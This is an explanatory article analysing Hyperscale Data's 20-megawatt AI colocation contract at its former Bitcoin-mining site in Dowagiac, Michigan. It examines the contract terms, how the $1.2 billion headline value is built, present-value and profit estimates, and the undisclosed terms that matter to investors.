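# Hyperscale Data's $1.2 billion AI data center deal in Michigan: what was signed and how to judge it

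## The company, the Dowagiac site and the business of hosting AI computers

On June 23, 2026, Alliance Cloud Services, a subsidiary of the Las Vegas company Hyperscale Data, signed a contract to host 20 megawatts of AI computers for a cloud company in California. Hyperscale Data has not named the customer. The computers are to go into a former factory in Dowagiac, a small city in southwest Michigan, where Hyperscale Data was mining Bitcoin at the time. The company values the contract at about $1.2 billion over 20 years. The initial term is 10 years, and that total assumes the customer also takes two five-year extensions, according to Hyperscale Data's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its notice of the deal to the US securities regulator.

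### Who supplies what

The customer is a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, often in buildings it doesn't own. It brings the chips and sells computing time on them to anyone who wants to train or run AI models. The site owner's business is called colocation, which means renting out space, power and cooling in a data center for customers' computers.

Hyperscale Data says Alliance Cloud Services will charge the neocloud a monthly fee based on how many kilowatts it has delivered, not on what the neocloud earns with them. The neocloud therefore takes the loss if the going rate for renting AI chips falls, at least until it can no longer pay its rent, and Alliance gets nothing extra even if the rate doubles.

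A larger project in Texas divides the work the same way. The neocloud Nscale leases a campus with power in Ward County from a Bitcoin miner and plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there to provide computing for Microsoft, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*.

Hyperscale Data also wants to do the neocloud's job. In July 2026 Converge Digest reported that the company was planning a separate engagement in which it would sell managed AI computing directly, under its own service model. That would expose it to the price of computing, which the June contract does not, so news about one deal is poor evidence about the other. Despite its name, Hyperscale Data is not a "hyperscaler", the usual word for giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

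People in this business measure data centers in megawatts, because electricity limits how many chips a building can run long before floor space does. The 20 megawatts in the contract are critical IT capacity, meaning the power available to the computers themselves, leaving out cooling and electrical losses. The site has to draw more than that from the grid. The ratio between the two is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

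PUE = total power the site draws ÷ power that reaches the computers

If the computers use 10 megawatts and the cooling and losses take another 3, the site draws 13 megawatts and its PUE is 1.3. A site with no cooling or losses would have a PUE of 1.0. Dowagiac had a supply of about 30 megawatts when the two sides signed, so it can run 20 megawatts of computers only if its PUE is 1.5 or lower. New data centers commonly have a PUE below 1.5, so the existing supply looks sufficient for the contract, though it leaves little for anything else.

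The company seems to have mixed up the two kinds of megawatt. Shortly before the signing, it told investors that 52 megawatts of computers (the 20 under contract plus 32 that the customer might take later) would use no more than 17 percent of a campus that might one day have 300 megawatts or more. The claim appears in DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data Negotiating to Bring $1B in Business to Michigan Campus*. But 17 percent is 52 divided by 300, with nothing added for cooling. In a September release, Hyperscale Data (2026) gave a figure of about 20 percent of 340 megawatts. That is 68 megawatts, or a PUE of about 1.3, which is much more believable.

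### The company

Hyperscale Data's shares trade on the NYSE American exchange under the symbol GPUS. Its executive chairman is Milton "Todd" Ault III, and its chief executive is William Horne, who has made most of the public statements about Dowagiac. The company used to be called Ault Alliance and turned toward AI and data centers in 2024 (Oladimeji, 2026, *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center*).

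It is still a holding company with very mixed businesses. The filing data in edgar.tools' *Hyperscale Data, Inc* cover crane rental, hotels, commercial lending, power electronics, a social gaming platform and AI software, alongside the data centers. The company's 2025 revenue was about $102 million, including about $21 million from Bitcoin mining.

This mix makes the company's overall results a poor measure of the Dowagiac deal. On November 19, 2026, Hyperscale Data (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $44.8 million, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The quarter ended on September 30, and the target date for the first 10 megawatts, half of the AI capacity, was September 21. Even if Alliance Cloud Services had delivered on time, the quarter's revenue would have included only about ten days of the monthly fees on that capacity.

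Sentinum, a wholly owned subsidiary of Hyperscale Data, runs the data center business and did the mining. Alliance Cloud Services bought the Dowagiac site, signed the contract and must deliver the capacity. DBusiness describes it as an indirect wholly owned subsidiary, meaning that Hyperscale Data owns all of it through another company. Ault Capital Group, another subsidiary, holds most of the businesses unrelated to data centers, including the lending, hotel and industrial businesses.

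Hyperscale Data intends to split off Ault Capital Group and currently expects to do so in 2027. In December 2024 it issued a million shares of Series F preferred stock to its common stockholders and to the holders of one class of preferred stock. Hyperscale Data stresses that only holders who choose to exchange their Series F shares will receive shares in Ault Capital Group. The remaining company would own data centers and digital assets, and the Dowagiac contract would be far more important to it than to the present group.

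The subsidiaries ACS and ACG are easy to confuse. Oladimeji (March 2026) wrote in *Hyperscale Data Buys 48.5 Acres to Expand Michigan Data Center Campus* that the company planned to divest ACS (Alliance Cloud Services), which is almost certainly an error for ACG. Taken literally, this would mean that the AI contract was about to leave the listed company. The company plans to keep the contract and divest the crane and hotel businesses.

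Bitcoin has become less prominent in how the company describes itself. In its September release, the company still called itself an AI data center company "anchored by Bitcoin," but it had dropped the phrase by its November results.

### The Dowagiac campus in spring 2026

The campus is essentially one building of about 617,000 square feet, on 34.5 acres at the edge of town. It was built in 1972 as a manufacturing plant. Alliance Cloud Services bought it in December 2020 for $3.9 million, according to Data Center Map's *Hyperscale Data Michigan*. That is a little over $6 per square foot, a price for an old factory. Some accounts, including Oladimeji's, date the acquisition to May 2022, when the parent, then named BitNile, bought the 30 percent of Alliance Cloud Services that it did not already own. December 2020 is the better date for the site itself, since Asianet Newsable reports that the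 company had been mining through Sentinum since March 2021.

In March 2026 Alliance Cloud Services arranged to buy another 48.5 acres, which would bring the campus to 83 acres. The first 20 megawatts go into the existing building, so they don't depend on the extra land.

Power is the tighter constraint. The site had a supply of about 30 megawatts, and Bitcoin mining used about 28 of them. Part of the building had been used for high-performance computing, the broader category that includes AI, since 2025, but in spring 2026 the site was still mainly a Bitcoin mine. Adding AI computers therefore meant cutting back on mining. At a PUE of 1.3, the first 10 megawatts of AI computers would draw 13 from the grid, so mining would have to fall by about 11. The full 20 megawatts would leave perhaps 4 for mining. In June the company expected to wind down mining over several months, but it turned off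 every mining machine on September 1.

### Why Bitcoin miners are turning to AI

A Bitcoin mine is a building full of computers that guess at a mathematical puzzle, and the Bitcoin network pays new coins to whoever guesses right. The owner has no customers and no contract. Income depends on the price of Bitcoin and on how many other computers are guessing, but the owner has to pay for electricity regardless. In April 2024 the network halved the number of new coins it pays out, as its rules require about every four years.

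Hyperscale Data's mining business was losing money before and after that. It had an operating loss of $12.6 million on revenue of $31.5 million in 2024, and $14.2 million on $22.6 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Registration filing summary*. (edgar.tools lists somewhat lower mining revenue, probably because its figures cover slightly less, but it also shows a decline.) The company began moving the Michigan site toward AI in 2024, partly because of mining's poor profitability, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Proxy filing summary* (2026).

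Spread evenly over 20 years, the $1.2 billion deal would bring in $60 million a year from 20 megawatts. All of the company's mining in 2025 brought in well under half that amount. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of hosting because it assumes the customer stays for the full 20 years and ignores the cost of conversion. Even so, the gap is large enough to explain why a miner would want to switch.

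A neocloud wants a miner's building for its grid connection. A new or larger connection can take years, because the utility may have to build substations and lines first. At Dowagiac, for example, Alliance Cloud Services reached an agreement in principle with the local utility in 2025 to raise the supply from about 30 megawatts to 300. The work would take 44 months from the signing of a formal authorization, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Hyperscale Data to scale Michigan data center to 300MW*. The first 10 megawatts under the June contract rely on the existing connection, and the target for them was 90 days. A neocloud with chips on order can't wait nearly four years to use them, so it will pay a good deal for a site that already has power.

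Horne often cites a remark by the head of digital asset research at VanEck, an investment firm, that miners able to convert their sites were "sitting on a gold mine" because their shares traded at a steep discount to those of ordinary data center companies. He reads the discount as a sign that Hyperscale Data's own shares are undervalued. He may be right, though a chief executive could be expected to think so. Shareholders may instead be pricing in the chance that some miners never finish the conversion, since a site with a signed contract and a grid connection is not yet a working data center.

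The site still needs a lot of work before it can host AI computers. A mining machine is a small box that draws three or four kilowatts, and fans blowing outside air through it usually keep it cool enough. A cabinet of Nvidia's recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Air alone cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so the building needs pipes to bring liquid to the chips and outdoor equipment to release the heat.

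Reliability is the other big difference. When the power fails at a mine, the owner loses a few hours of coins, and some miners switch off on purpose when electricity is expensive. AI customers won't accept such interruptions, because a fault in one part of a large cluster can halt a job running on thousands of chips. The Dowagiac contract provides for service credits and penalties. A host needs batteries, backup generators and spare power routes, most of which a mine does without. It also needs fast fiber-optic links, which a mine doesn't need because mining sends very little data in or out.

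The old factory provided a building, some land and about 30 megawatts of power, and Alliance Cloud Services has to build most of the rest. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) reviews recent deals and finds that the success of such projects depends on customer commitments and financing as well as power. One of the deals involved Hut 8, another company that started in Bitcoin mining.

The first thing to check about the Dowagiac deal is the contract, because it sets what each side owes and when either can walk away. Without those terms, it is hard to say what the $1.2 billion includes. The figure also means little unless the customer can pay, so the customer's finances come next, along with the terms other hosts have obtained. After that comes the construction, which can be checked against two dates, September 21 for the first 10 megawatts and about December 20 for the other 10. Hyperscale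 Data has to raise money for this work, possibly at its shareholders' expense. The expansion plans come last, since nobody will finance another 32 megawatts at Dowagiac if the first 20 do not run.

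## What the contract obliges each side to do

On June 23, Alliance Cloud Services and its customer signed a master services agreement, which sets the terms on which Alliance will provide colocation. Hyperscale Data described the agreement the next day in a Form 8-K filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It attached the contract as Exhibit 10.1 but redacted confidential passages and omitted the annexes, the schedules and some exhibits.

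The 8-K describes the contract in about a page. The description is fairly good on dates and the first payments, but it gives no price. Hyperscale Data makes this summary subject to the text of the exhibit, so the exhibit governs wherever the two differ.

Alliance owes the work, not its listed parent, Hyperscale Data. The 8-K does not mention a guarantee by Hyperscale Data or by any owner of the customer. If no guarantees exist, each side could normally claim only against the company that signed. Hyperscale Data also states that neither it nor its affiliates have any material relationship with the customer apart from the contract. Having that statement in a securities filing is useful because the group includes a lending business and invests in many other companies, so a reader might otherwise wonder whether it had financed the customer.

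### The space and the ten-year term

The customer gets an exclusive license to use part of the building. A license is permission to use a space and usually gives the holder weaker rights than a lease, which creates an interest in the property itself. Alliance can still host other customers elsewhere on the campus if it has enough electricity.

The term starts when Alliance delivers the space and electrical capacity for a phase, even if the customer's chips aren't yet running or in the building. The first "contract year" can be longer than 12 months because it lasts until the first anniversary of the delivery of Phase 1 (the first 10 megawatts) or of December 23, 2026, whichever is later. Nine 12-month years follow, and the term then runs to the end of the month.

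If Alliance had delivered Phase 1 on its target date of September 21, 2026, the tenth contract year would end on December 22, 2036, and the initial term would end on December 31, a little over ten years and three months after it began. Delivery on December 1, 2026 would not change the term's end date, which moves only if Phase 1 slips into 2027. The customer would therefore get ten weeks less hosting, and Alliance would permanently lose ten weeks of fees.

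Under this formula, the license for Phase 2, the other 10 megawatts, expires at the same time as the license for Phase 1. If Alliance delivered Phase 2 in June 2027, about six months late, it would collect fees on that phase for about nine and a half years instead of ten.

After that, the customer can choose to extend the contract twice, for five years each time, and Alliance must keep hosting if it does. The customer can also leave at the end of 2036. Hyperscale Data does not disclose in the 8-K the price for the extension years or how much notice the customer must give.

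### What the customer pays

The customer owed two payments at signing, a one-time charge of $5 million and a cash security deposit of $5.6 million. On June 29, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that the customer had provided $10.6 million in deposits and non-recurring charges, the sum of the two, so the customer has met its first obligation. The amount is small for a deal of this size, roughly two months of fees at the average of $60 million a year, but a customer with no serious intention of moving in would be unlikely to pay it.

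Alliance earned the $5 million charge as soon as it received the money. It has to refund the charge only if Alliance fails to substantially complete the remaining fit-out (the work of equipping the space) and the customer then uses its right to terminate for that reason. A customer that stays despite the failure gets no refund of this charge, nor does one that leaves because its own business has declined. In construction contracts, "substantially complete" usually means that the space is fit for use, even if some minor work remains.

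The security deposit remains the customer's money unless the customer defaults. It shrinks by a third of its original amount on each of the first three anniversaries of Phase 2's target date, as long as the customer is not in default. With a target date of December 20, 2026, the deposit would fall by about $1.87 million in December 2027 and again in December 2028, and would reach zero in December 2029, with seven years left in the initial term.

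This schedule is tied to the target date, not the date Alliance delivers. If Phase 2 came a full year late, the first one-third reduction in the deposit would fall on the day the customer got the space. Even at its full size, the deposit covers little more than one month of average fees for the whole 20 megawatts, which would help Alliance through a late payment but not through the loss of the customer.

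The customer must also make one-time payments connected with the fit-out of both phases. Hyperscale Data does not disclose the amounts in the 8-K, though they matter because they reduce how much the company has to raise.

Most of the money is supposed to come from the monthly fee for each kilowatt delivered. Once Alliance has delivered all of Phase 1, the customer owes the fee on 10,000 kilowatts. Because the fee is based on delivered capacity, the customer seems to bear the risk of a slow start. A neocloud that had installed only half its chips would still pay for all the capacity Alliance had made available. Alliance earns no monthly fee on capacity it has not delivered.

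The customer prepays part of the monthly fee, though the 8-K does not give the share or the timing. Prepayment would help Alliance pay for construction, but it would not increase the total Alliance receives, since later payments would be smaller.

### What Alliance has to build, and by when

Alliance has to "construct, equip, and commission" both phases. Commissioning means testing the finished power and cooling systems before handing them over. The two phases are in different parts of the customer's area, and each consists of power modules for 10 megawatts of critical IT capacity.

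The target dates are 90 and 180 days after signing, or September 21 and December 20, 2026. Elsewhere in the same 8-K, Hyperscale Data gives the Phase 2 target as the end of 2026. The difference is only 11 days, but the looser wording suggests that the company regards the date as approximate.

Alliance must therefore do the building work, but the dates are targets. How much a target date protects the customer depends on what happens when the host misses it. Many colocation contracts commit the host only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the date, and some rule out any liability for being late. Stricter contracts give the customer free service for each day of delay, or let it leave once a final deadline has passed. The Dowagiac contract has provisions on service credits, penalties and termination, but Hyperscale Data does not explain in the 8-K which of them apply to late delivery.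 A news report that Alliance had missed the September 21 target would therefore not by itself show that Alliance had broken the contract or that the customer could leave.

Delay costs Alliance money even if there is no penalty. Fees average $60 million a year for 20 megawatts, so Alliance misses out on about $2.5 million for each month that one of the 10-megawatt phases is late. The figure may be lower in the early years if the fee rises over time.

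In September, Hyperscale Data announced that it had agreed with the customer to stop Bitcoin mining at Dowagiac immediately, after the customer had inspected the site. The company presented the shutdown as part of meeting the contract's requirements. The contract may already have required mining to stop by then, but the order of events makes it more likely that the customer asked for this after seeing the building. Either way, it is mildly encouraging that the customer had seen the site and was still working with Alliance three weeks before the first target date.

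### The terms that Hyperscale Data has not disclosed in the 8-K

SEC rules let a company redact parts of a contract that are not material to investors and that it treats as private. Law Insider's *Master Colocation Services Agreement Service Order MCSA-001*, for a site in Vernon, California, carries a notice citing these grounds. Companies often use the rule to hide prices from future customers. Hyperscale Data invokes the same rule and marks each redaction in Exhibit 10.1 with a bracketed asterisk. It has agreed to give the full text to the SEC on request but has not offered it to shareholders.

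The missing schedules may matter as much as the redactions. H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024), a colocation contract with a customer called The Cloud Minders, includes all its exhibits and any later amendments as part of the agreement. Attachments of this kind often contain the prices, delivery terms and service levels, and the main text can look complete without them.

| Term | What the 8-K discloses | What it leaves open |
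|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | A fee based on kilowatts delivered, partly prepaid | The rate and the prepaid share |
| Annual price increases | Recurring charges "for each Contract Year" | Whether the rate rises, and how fast |
| Electricity | Nothing on who pays | Whether the fee includes it |
| Fit-out payments | One-time payments for both phases | Amounts and due dates |
| Service credits and penalties | Provisions exist | Triggers, amounts and any cap |
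| Late delivery | Target dates | Any grace period, penalty or final deadline |
| Termination by the customer | A right linked to unfinished fit-out | The deadline, and any other grounds |
| Termination by Alliance | Provisions on termination and customer default | What counts as default, and what the customer then owes |

The most expensive gap is probably who pays for electricity. At a PUE of 1.3, a site running 20 megawatts of computers at full load draws 26 megawatts, or about 228 million kilowatt-hours a year. Each one-cent increase in the utility's price per kilowatt-hour would add about $2.3 million to the annual bill. The customer bears that risk if it pays for power separately, but Alliance bears it for ten years, and possibly 20, if the monthly fee includes power at a fixed price.

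Other hosts protect themselves against rising costs. The standard contract of Centersquare, another colocation provider, lets it raise a customer's charges in proportion to increases in its utility costs (*Master Services Agreement*, 2024). The price also rises each year by 3 percent or the rate of inflation, whichever is greater. At 3 percent a year, the fee in the tenth year would be about 30 percent higher than in the first.

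The Dowagiac contract may well have clauses like these. Hyperscale Data's reference to recurring charges "for each Contract Year" fits a fee that changes annually, though it would also fit a flat one. But a customer taking 20 megawatts negotiates its own terms, so Centersquare's standard wording doesn't show what terms Alliance obtained.

The termination terms determine how firm the ten-year commitment is. The refund clause shows that the customer can leave if Alliance doesn't finish the fit-out. But the customer might also want to leave if Alliance met all its obligations and the price of renting AI chips collapsed in, say, 2029. Under strict terms, it would owe most or all of the fees for the remaining years. If the terms are lenient, it might owe only a few months' fees and lose what remained of its deposit, which would make the commitment much shorter in practice. The contract also limits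 each side's liability, according to the 8-K, so there may be a cap on what Alliance could recover even from a customer clearly at fault.

### The extra 32 megawatts

According to the 8-K, the customer has a right of first offer on an additional 32 megawatts, "if available", which is a good deal weaker than an option. Hyperscale Data has described this differently elsewhere. In its June 29 and September releases, the company called it "a right to an additional 32 MW". It also referred to "expansion options" in July and to the customer's "options for the additional power" in the September release.

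An office lease illustrates the difference between an option and a right of first offer. A company rents the third floor of a building and may want the fourth. With an option, it can require the landlord to lease it the fourth floor at a price they agreed in advance. With a right of first offer, it has to wait until the fourth floor becomes available, and the landlord must then make it an offer before approaching anyone else. If the company finds the rent too high, it can decline, and the landlord may look for another tenant. If the fourth floor never becomes available, the company gets nothing and usually has no grounds for complaint.

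The Dowagiac site's supply of about 30 megawatts cannot power 52 megawatts of computers, so Alliance will have no more capacity to offer until the utility or another source provides more power. A right of first offer suits that situation, because Alliance would be reckless to promise 32 megawatts that it has no means of delivering. An option would expose Alliance to a claim if the customer asked for the capacity and the power was not there.

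There is some evidence on the other side. In the 8-K, Hyperscale Data also writes of the customer "exercising" its right within two years, which is how people usually talk about options. The company estimates that this would bring the total to about $3 billion, a figure it could hardly calculate without assuming a price. The extra $1.8 billion comes to about $56 million per megawatt, close to the $60 million per megawatt in the original total. The contract may fix a price for the 32 megawatts, or the company may have just applied the existing one.

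The customer's right to expand depends on what Exhibit 10.1 requires Alliance to do when the customer asks for more capacity. If Alliance "shall provide" it at a stated price, the customer has something close to an option, whatever the clause is called. If Alliance must only make an offer when capacity becomes available, the releases have overstated the customer's right. The second reading is more likely, given the words "if available" and the lack of electrical power. It would mean that neither side has committed to the transaction that would bring in the extra $1.8 billion.

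The deadlines don't match either. In the 8-K, the $3 billion total assumes that the customer acts within two years of signing, by June 23, 2028. In the June 29 and September releases, the two years run from the start of the initial term, which begins only on delivery. That deadline could not fall before September 2028 even if Phase 1 had arrived on time, and any delay would push it back.

### Telling a commitment from a target or a hope

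One way to test any statement about the deal is to ask who would breach the contract if it didn't come true. The customer would have breached it by not paying the $5 million at signing, and Alliance would breach it by never building Phase 2. Delivering Phase 2 in February 2027 might not breach it, because December 20 is a target and the consequences of missing it are undisclosed. The customer could leave at the end of the initial term, or never take another megawatt, without breaching it.

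The test works badly on large totals because they mix all of these together. In the 8-K, the $1.2 billion depends on both extensions and on Alliance meeting its own obligations. Later descriptions sometimes omitted those conditions. In July, Hyperscale Data described the deal as a "10-year master services agreement" valued at about $1.2 billion. That combines the length of the initial term with the value of the maximum 20-year term, so a reader who divided the value by the length would get $120 million a year, twice the correct average. The stated amount also rose slightly, from "approximately" $1.2 billion in the 8-K to "in excess of" $1.2 billion in the June 29 release.

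Hyperscale Data filed its description of the contract with the SEC, but it only "furnished" the accompanying press release. Investors who relied on a misleading statement in a filed document can sue under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section does not cover furnished material, though the general rules against securities fraud still do. The filed description therefore deserves more trust where the two disagree, as they do on the 32 megawatts. The $3 billion total is also in the filed text, but it is still only an estimate, and it assumes the customer takes capacity that Alliance doesn't have.

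If the two sides materially change the contract, or one ends it early, Hyperscale Data would normally have to file a new 8-K within four business days. A missed target date does not by itself require one. For news of delays, investors depend largely on the company's quarterly reports and the monthly progress reports it said in June it planned to publish.

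## What the $1.2 billion figure counts

The $1.2 billion is the revenue, before any costs, that Alliance would collect by the end of 2046 if it delivers both phases and the customer takes both extensions. Hyperscale Data calls this the "total contract value" in the 8-K. A dollar due in 2046 counts the same in this total as a dollar due next month.

### From the total to a monthly price

The average of $60 million a year for 20 megawatts works out at $3 million per megawatt per year. To compare colocation deals, people in the business usually go a step further and calculate the price per kilowatt-month, which is the monthly fee divided by the kilowatts of critical IT capacity. Twenty megawatts is 20,000 kilowatts and 20 years is 240 months, so:

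$1,200,000,000 ÷ (20,000 kilowatts × 240 months) = $250 per kilowatt-month

The true average monthly price could be slightly lower, because the $1.2 billion may include one-time payments. Hyperscale Data mentions the $5 million up-front charge and the fit-out payments in the 8-K but doesn't make clear whether the total includes them. Every $10 million of one-time payments in the total would lower the monthly price by about $2, so the difference matters only if the fit-out payments are very large.

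The refundable security deposit shouldn't count. Of the $10.6 million that Hyperscale Data reported receiving by June 29, only the $5 million charge is revenue, about 0.4 percent of the headline value.

A common mistake is to divide the $1.2 billion by 10 years instead of 20. Enki AI's *Hyperscale Data AI Compute Offtake, $1.2 B Deal With Neocloud* describes a 10-year agreement and gives its revenue as about $6 million per megawatt per year, or $500 per kilowatt-month. Both figures are double the correct average. The mistake is easy to make because Converge Digest and Benzinga's *Hyperscale Data Expects To Sign Agreement In Coming Weeks* (2026) repeated the company's "10-year" label.

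The error makes the deal look far safer than it is. Enki AI puts the cost of building a new AI facility at more than $20 million per megawatt. At $6 million a year, the owner of such a facility would recover $20 million in a little over three years, before running costs. At $3 million a year it would take nearly seven, most of the initial term. (Converting an existing building like the one in Dowagiac should cost less.)

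Headline totals are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. The $7.5 billion lease reported in Construction Owners' *Applied Digital Secures $7.5B Hyperscaler Lease*, for example, covers about 15 years. A price per kilowatt-month adjusts for the length of the contract, but not for differences in what the price includes.

### How the estimate grew in nine days

DBusiness reported that on June 15, before signing, Hyperscale Data told investors that agreements of this kind typically bring in more than $1 billion over 20 years. The company said another 32 megawatts would add about $1.5 billion, for a total of about $2.5 billion. By June 24, its estimates had risen to about $1.2 billion for the agreement and $3 billion in total.

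| Capacity | June 15 estimate | June 24 estimate | Average price per kilowatt-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 megawatts | Over $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $208, then $250 |
| Additional 32 megawatts | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $195, then $234 |
| All 52 megawatts | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $200, then $240 |

In the 8-K, Hyperscale Data does not explain the increase. It may be partly because the June 15 figure for the first 20 megawatts was a minimum for a type of contract, while the later one came from a signed agreement. But the estimate for the additional 32 megawatts was not a minimum, and it also rose by 20 percent. This suggests that the price changed, or that the company projected it differently. The two sides may have agreed on a higher fee, or they may have kept the same opening fee and added an annual increase of just under 2 percent, which would also raise a 20-year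 total by 20 percent.

On both dates, the company valued the additional capacity about 6 percent lower per megawatt than the first 20 megawatts. It may expect a lower price or fewer years of fees, since the extra capacity would arrive later. The gap could also be due to rounding, since the figures are such round numbers.

The estimate has barely changed since then. Hyperscale Data still put the contract's expected value at about $1.2 billion in the title of its September 2 release.

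### The ten years the customer has signed for

If the monthly fee never changes, the initial ten-year term brings in half the total, or $600 million. If the fee rises each year, the initial term brings in less than half.

Suppose the fee rises 3 percent a year. This rate is an assumption, since Hyperscale Data does not disclose in the 8-K whether the fee rises at all. Each year's fees are then 1.03 times the previous year's, and the total over 20 years is:

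first-year fees × (1.03²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 = first-year fees × 26.87

For that to equal $1.2 billion, the first-year fees must be about $44.7 million, or $186 per kilowatt-month. The same formula, for 10 years instead of 20, gives a multiplier of 11.46, so the initial term brings in about $512 million. In the twentieth year, the customer would pay $326 per kilowatt-month.

Some hosts raise prices faster. The hosting company Hivelocity (2023) raises its prices each year by 5 percent or the rate of inflation, whichever is greater. At 5 percent a year, the Dowagiac fee would have to start at about $151 to produce the same $1.2 billion, and the initial term would be worth about $456 million. For a given headline total, a faster annual increase is worse for Alliance because more of the money falls in years the customer hasn't committed to.

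The security deposit is weak evidence of the opening price. Landlords often set deposits at some number of months' rent, and $5.6 million is one and a half months of fees on 20 megawatts at $187 per kilowatt, almost exactly the first-year price in the 3 percent case. But it is also two months at $140, so the match may well be a coincidence. Still, annual increases are common in colocation, so the opening price is probably closer to $186 than to $250.

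The extension years are also less certain, because the customer decides whether to extend. Hyperscale Data would have needed a price for those years to calculate a 20-year total, so the contract probably fixes one or sets a formula. If so, the customer will tend to extend if that price is below the market rate in 2036, and to leave or renegotiate if it is above. Alliance would then keep the customer when it could have charged someone else more, and could lose it when replacements are hard to find. The expense and disruption of moving thousands of chips should make the customer more willing to stay, but the chips installed in 2026 will be long obsolete by 2036, and a customer that has to replace them anyway can put the new ones in another building.

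### What the fees are worth today

A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime and because the payment might never arrive. Present value adjusts for this:

present value = payment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years until payment)

The discount rate is the annual return an investor would demand for taking the risk. At 12 percent, $60 million due in a year is worth $53.6 million now. The same amount due in ten years is worth $19.3 million, and in 20 years only $6.2 million. Adding up all 20 years of flat fees gives about $448 million, of which the first ten years contribute about $339 million. (These figures treat each year's fees as arriving at the end of the year. Counting them month by month would add about 5 percent.)

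The extension years therefore supply half of the headline value but only about a quarter of the present value, or about $109 million. Even that figure is too high, because it assumes the customer will take both extensions. If the customer had an even chance of taking the first and, having taken it, an even chance of taking the second, the whole contract's present value would be about $384 million. An investor who wrongly believed the customer had committed to 20 years would therefore overestimate the present value, but by much less than the undiscounted totals suggest.

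The 12 percent figure is a judgment. One comparison is the 13 percent a year that the company pays on its Series D preferred stock, a type of share with a fixed dividend. In November 2026 Hyperscale Data (2026) declared a monthly dividend of about 27 cents a share, or $3.25 a year, on the $25 a share it uses to calculate the dividend. Lenders with a claim on the contract's fees would probably accept a lower return, since a company has to pay its lenders before its preferred stockholders. But the fees depend on an unnamed customer and on a building that was still a Bitcoin mine when the two sides signed.

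The present value of the fees depends on the discount rate. At 8 percent, which might suit a very creditworthy tenant in a finished building, flat fees would be worth $589 million over 20 years and $403 million over ten. At 15 percent, they would be worth $376 million and $301 million.

### How much of the revenue is profit

Sixty million dollars a year would be a lot of money for Hyperscale Data, since it comes to $15 million a quarter, a third of the $44.8 million in revenue the company reported for the third quarter of 2026. But the group has had plenty of revenue without making a profit. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $78.9 million and a net loss of $54.1 million, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Its overheads and other costs and losses were larger than its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold), which was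 $23.9 million.

The amount Alliance keeps from the Dowagiac fee depends mainly on who pays for electricity. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with full load and a PUE of 1.3, electricity would cost about $18 million a year, or $76 per kilowatt-month. A flat fee of $250 that included electricity would leave $174 for everything else. In the 3 percent case, the opening fee of $186 would leave $110.

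A fixed fee that included electricity would also become riskier over time. If the utility's price rose 3 percent a year while the fee stayed flat, electricity would cost about $32 million in the twentieth year, more than half of the fee.

The customer seems more likely to pay for electricity separately. Alliance charges the monthly fee on the kilowatts it delivers, whether or not the customer uses them, while an electricity bill depends largely on use. Switch, which runs large data centers, charges separately for power and can raise those charges when its utilities charge more. This evidence doesn't establish what the Dowagiac contract requires.

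Even if the customer reimburses Alliance separately for electricity, Hyperscale Data may be counting those reimbursements in the $1.2 billion. If so, about $360 million of the total would go to the utility, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Alliance would be protected from electricity price increases but would earn nothing on that part of the revenue.

There are running costs besides electricity. Hyperscale Data calls the Dowagiac payment a colocation fee, and a colocation host usually has to staff the site and maintain the power and cooling out of its fees. In the Texas project mentioned earlier, Nscale instead rents its campus from the Bitcoin miner Ionic Digital on a triple-net lease, The Energy Mag reports. The tenant under such a lease normally pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the owner keeps most of what it receives. Hyperscale Data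 does not describe the Dowagiac contract as a triple-net lease.

On August 4, Hyperscale Data (2026) forecast that its revenue in 2027 would be between $300 million and $350 million, and put adjusted EBITDA for the year at between $60 million and $80 million. Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation, amortization and other items such as stock-based pay. A full year of fees on 20 megawatts would be about $45 million if the fee starts low and rises 3 percent a year, or $60 million if it is flat. That is 13 to 20 percent of the projected revenue.

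The contract's share of projected EBITDA could be much larger. If running costs other than electricity were a fifth of the fees, and the customer paid for electricity separately, Alliance would contribute $36 million to $48 million. If the fees also covered electricity, the contribution would fall to about $18 million to $30 million. Hyperscale Data's forecast has no separate figure for Michigan, so investors can't use it to tell which case is closer to the truth.

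EBITDA also makes a data center look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out depreciation, which spreads the cost of the building work over the years of use, and interest on any money borrowed for it. Management expects to spend more than $100 million on the Michigan site, according to Quartr, and the fees have to repay that before shareholders gain anything.

Every row in the table below assumes 20 megawatts in service for the whole period and a 20-year total of $1.2 billion before deductions. The electricity rows deduct only electricity costs, assuming a constant 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.3.

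| Assumption | Initial term (10 years) | Maximum term (20 years) | First-year price per kilowatt-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $600 million | $1,200 million | $250 |
| Fee rising 3% a year | $512 million | $1,200 million | $186 |
| Flat fee, present value at 12% | $339 million | $448 million | $250 |
| Fee rising 3% a year, present value at 12% | $281 million | $403 million | $186 |
| Flat fee after electricity | $418 million | $836 million | $174 |
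| Flat fee after electricity, present value at 12% | $236 million | $312 million | $174 |

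## Whether the customer can pay, and how the terms compare with similar deals

All of these values depend on the customer paying every month for at least ten years, and outsiders have very little information to judge whether it can. Hyperscale Data describes it only as a neocloud provider based in California. The customer paid the $10.6 million due at signing within six days.

The company did not name the customer in the 8-K or in its June 29 and September 2 releases, and Oladimeji still called it unnamed on September 3. Hyperscale Data may never have to name it, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides at least 10 percent of the total, but not who the customer is. A full year of Dowagiac fees should pass that threshold in 2027, so its annual report for that year should at least show how much the customer has paid.

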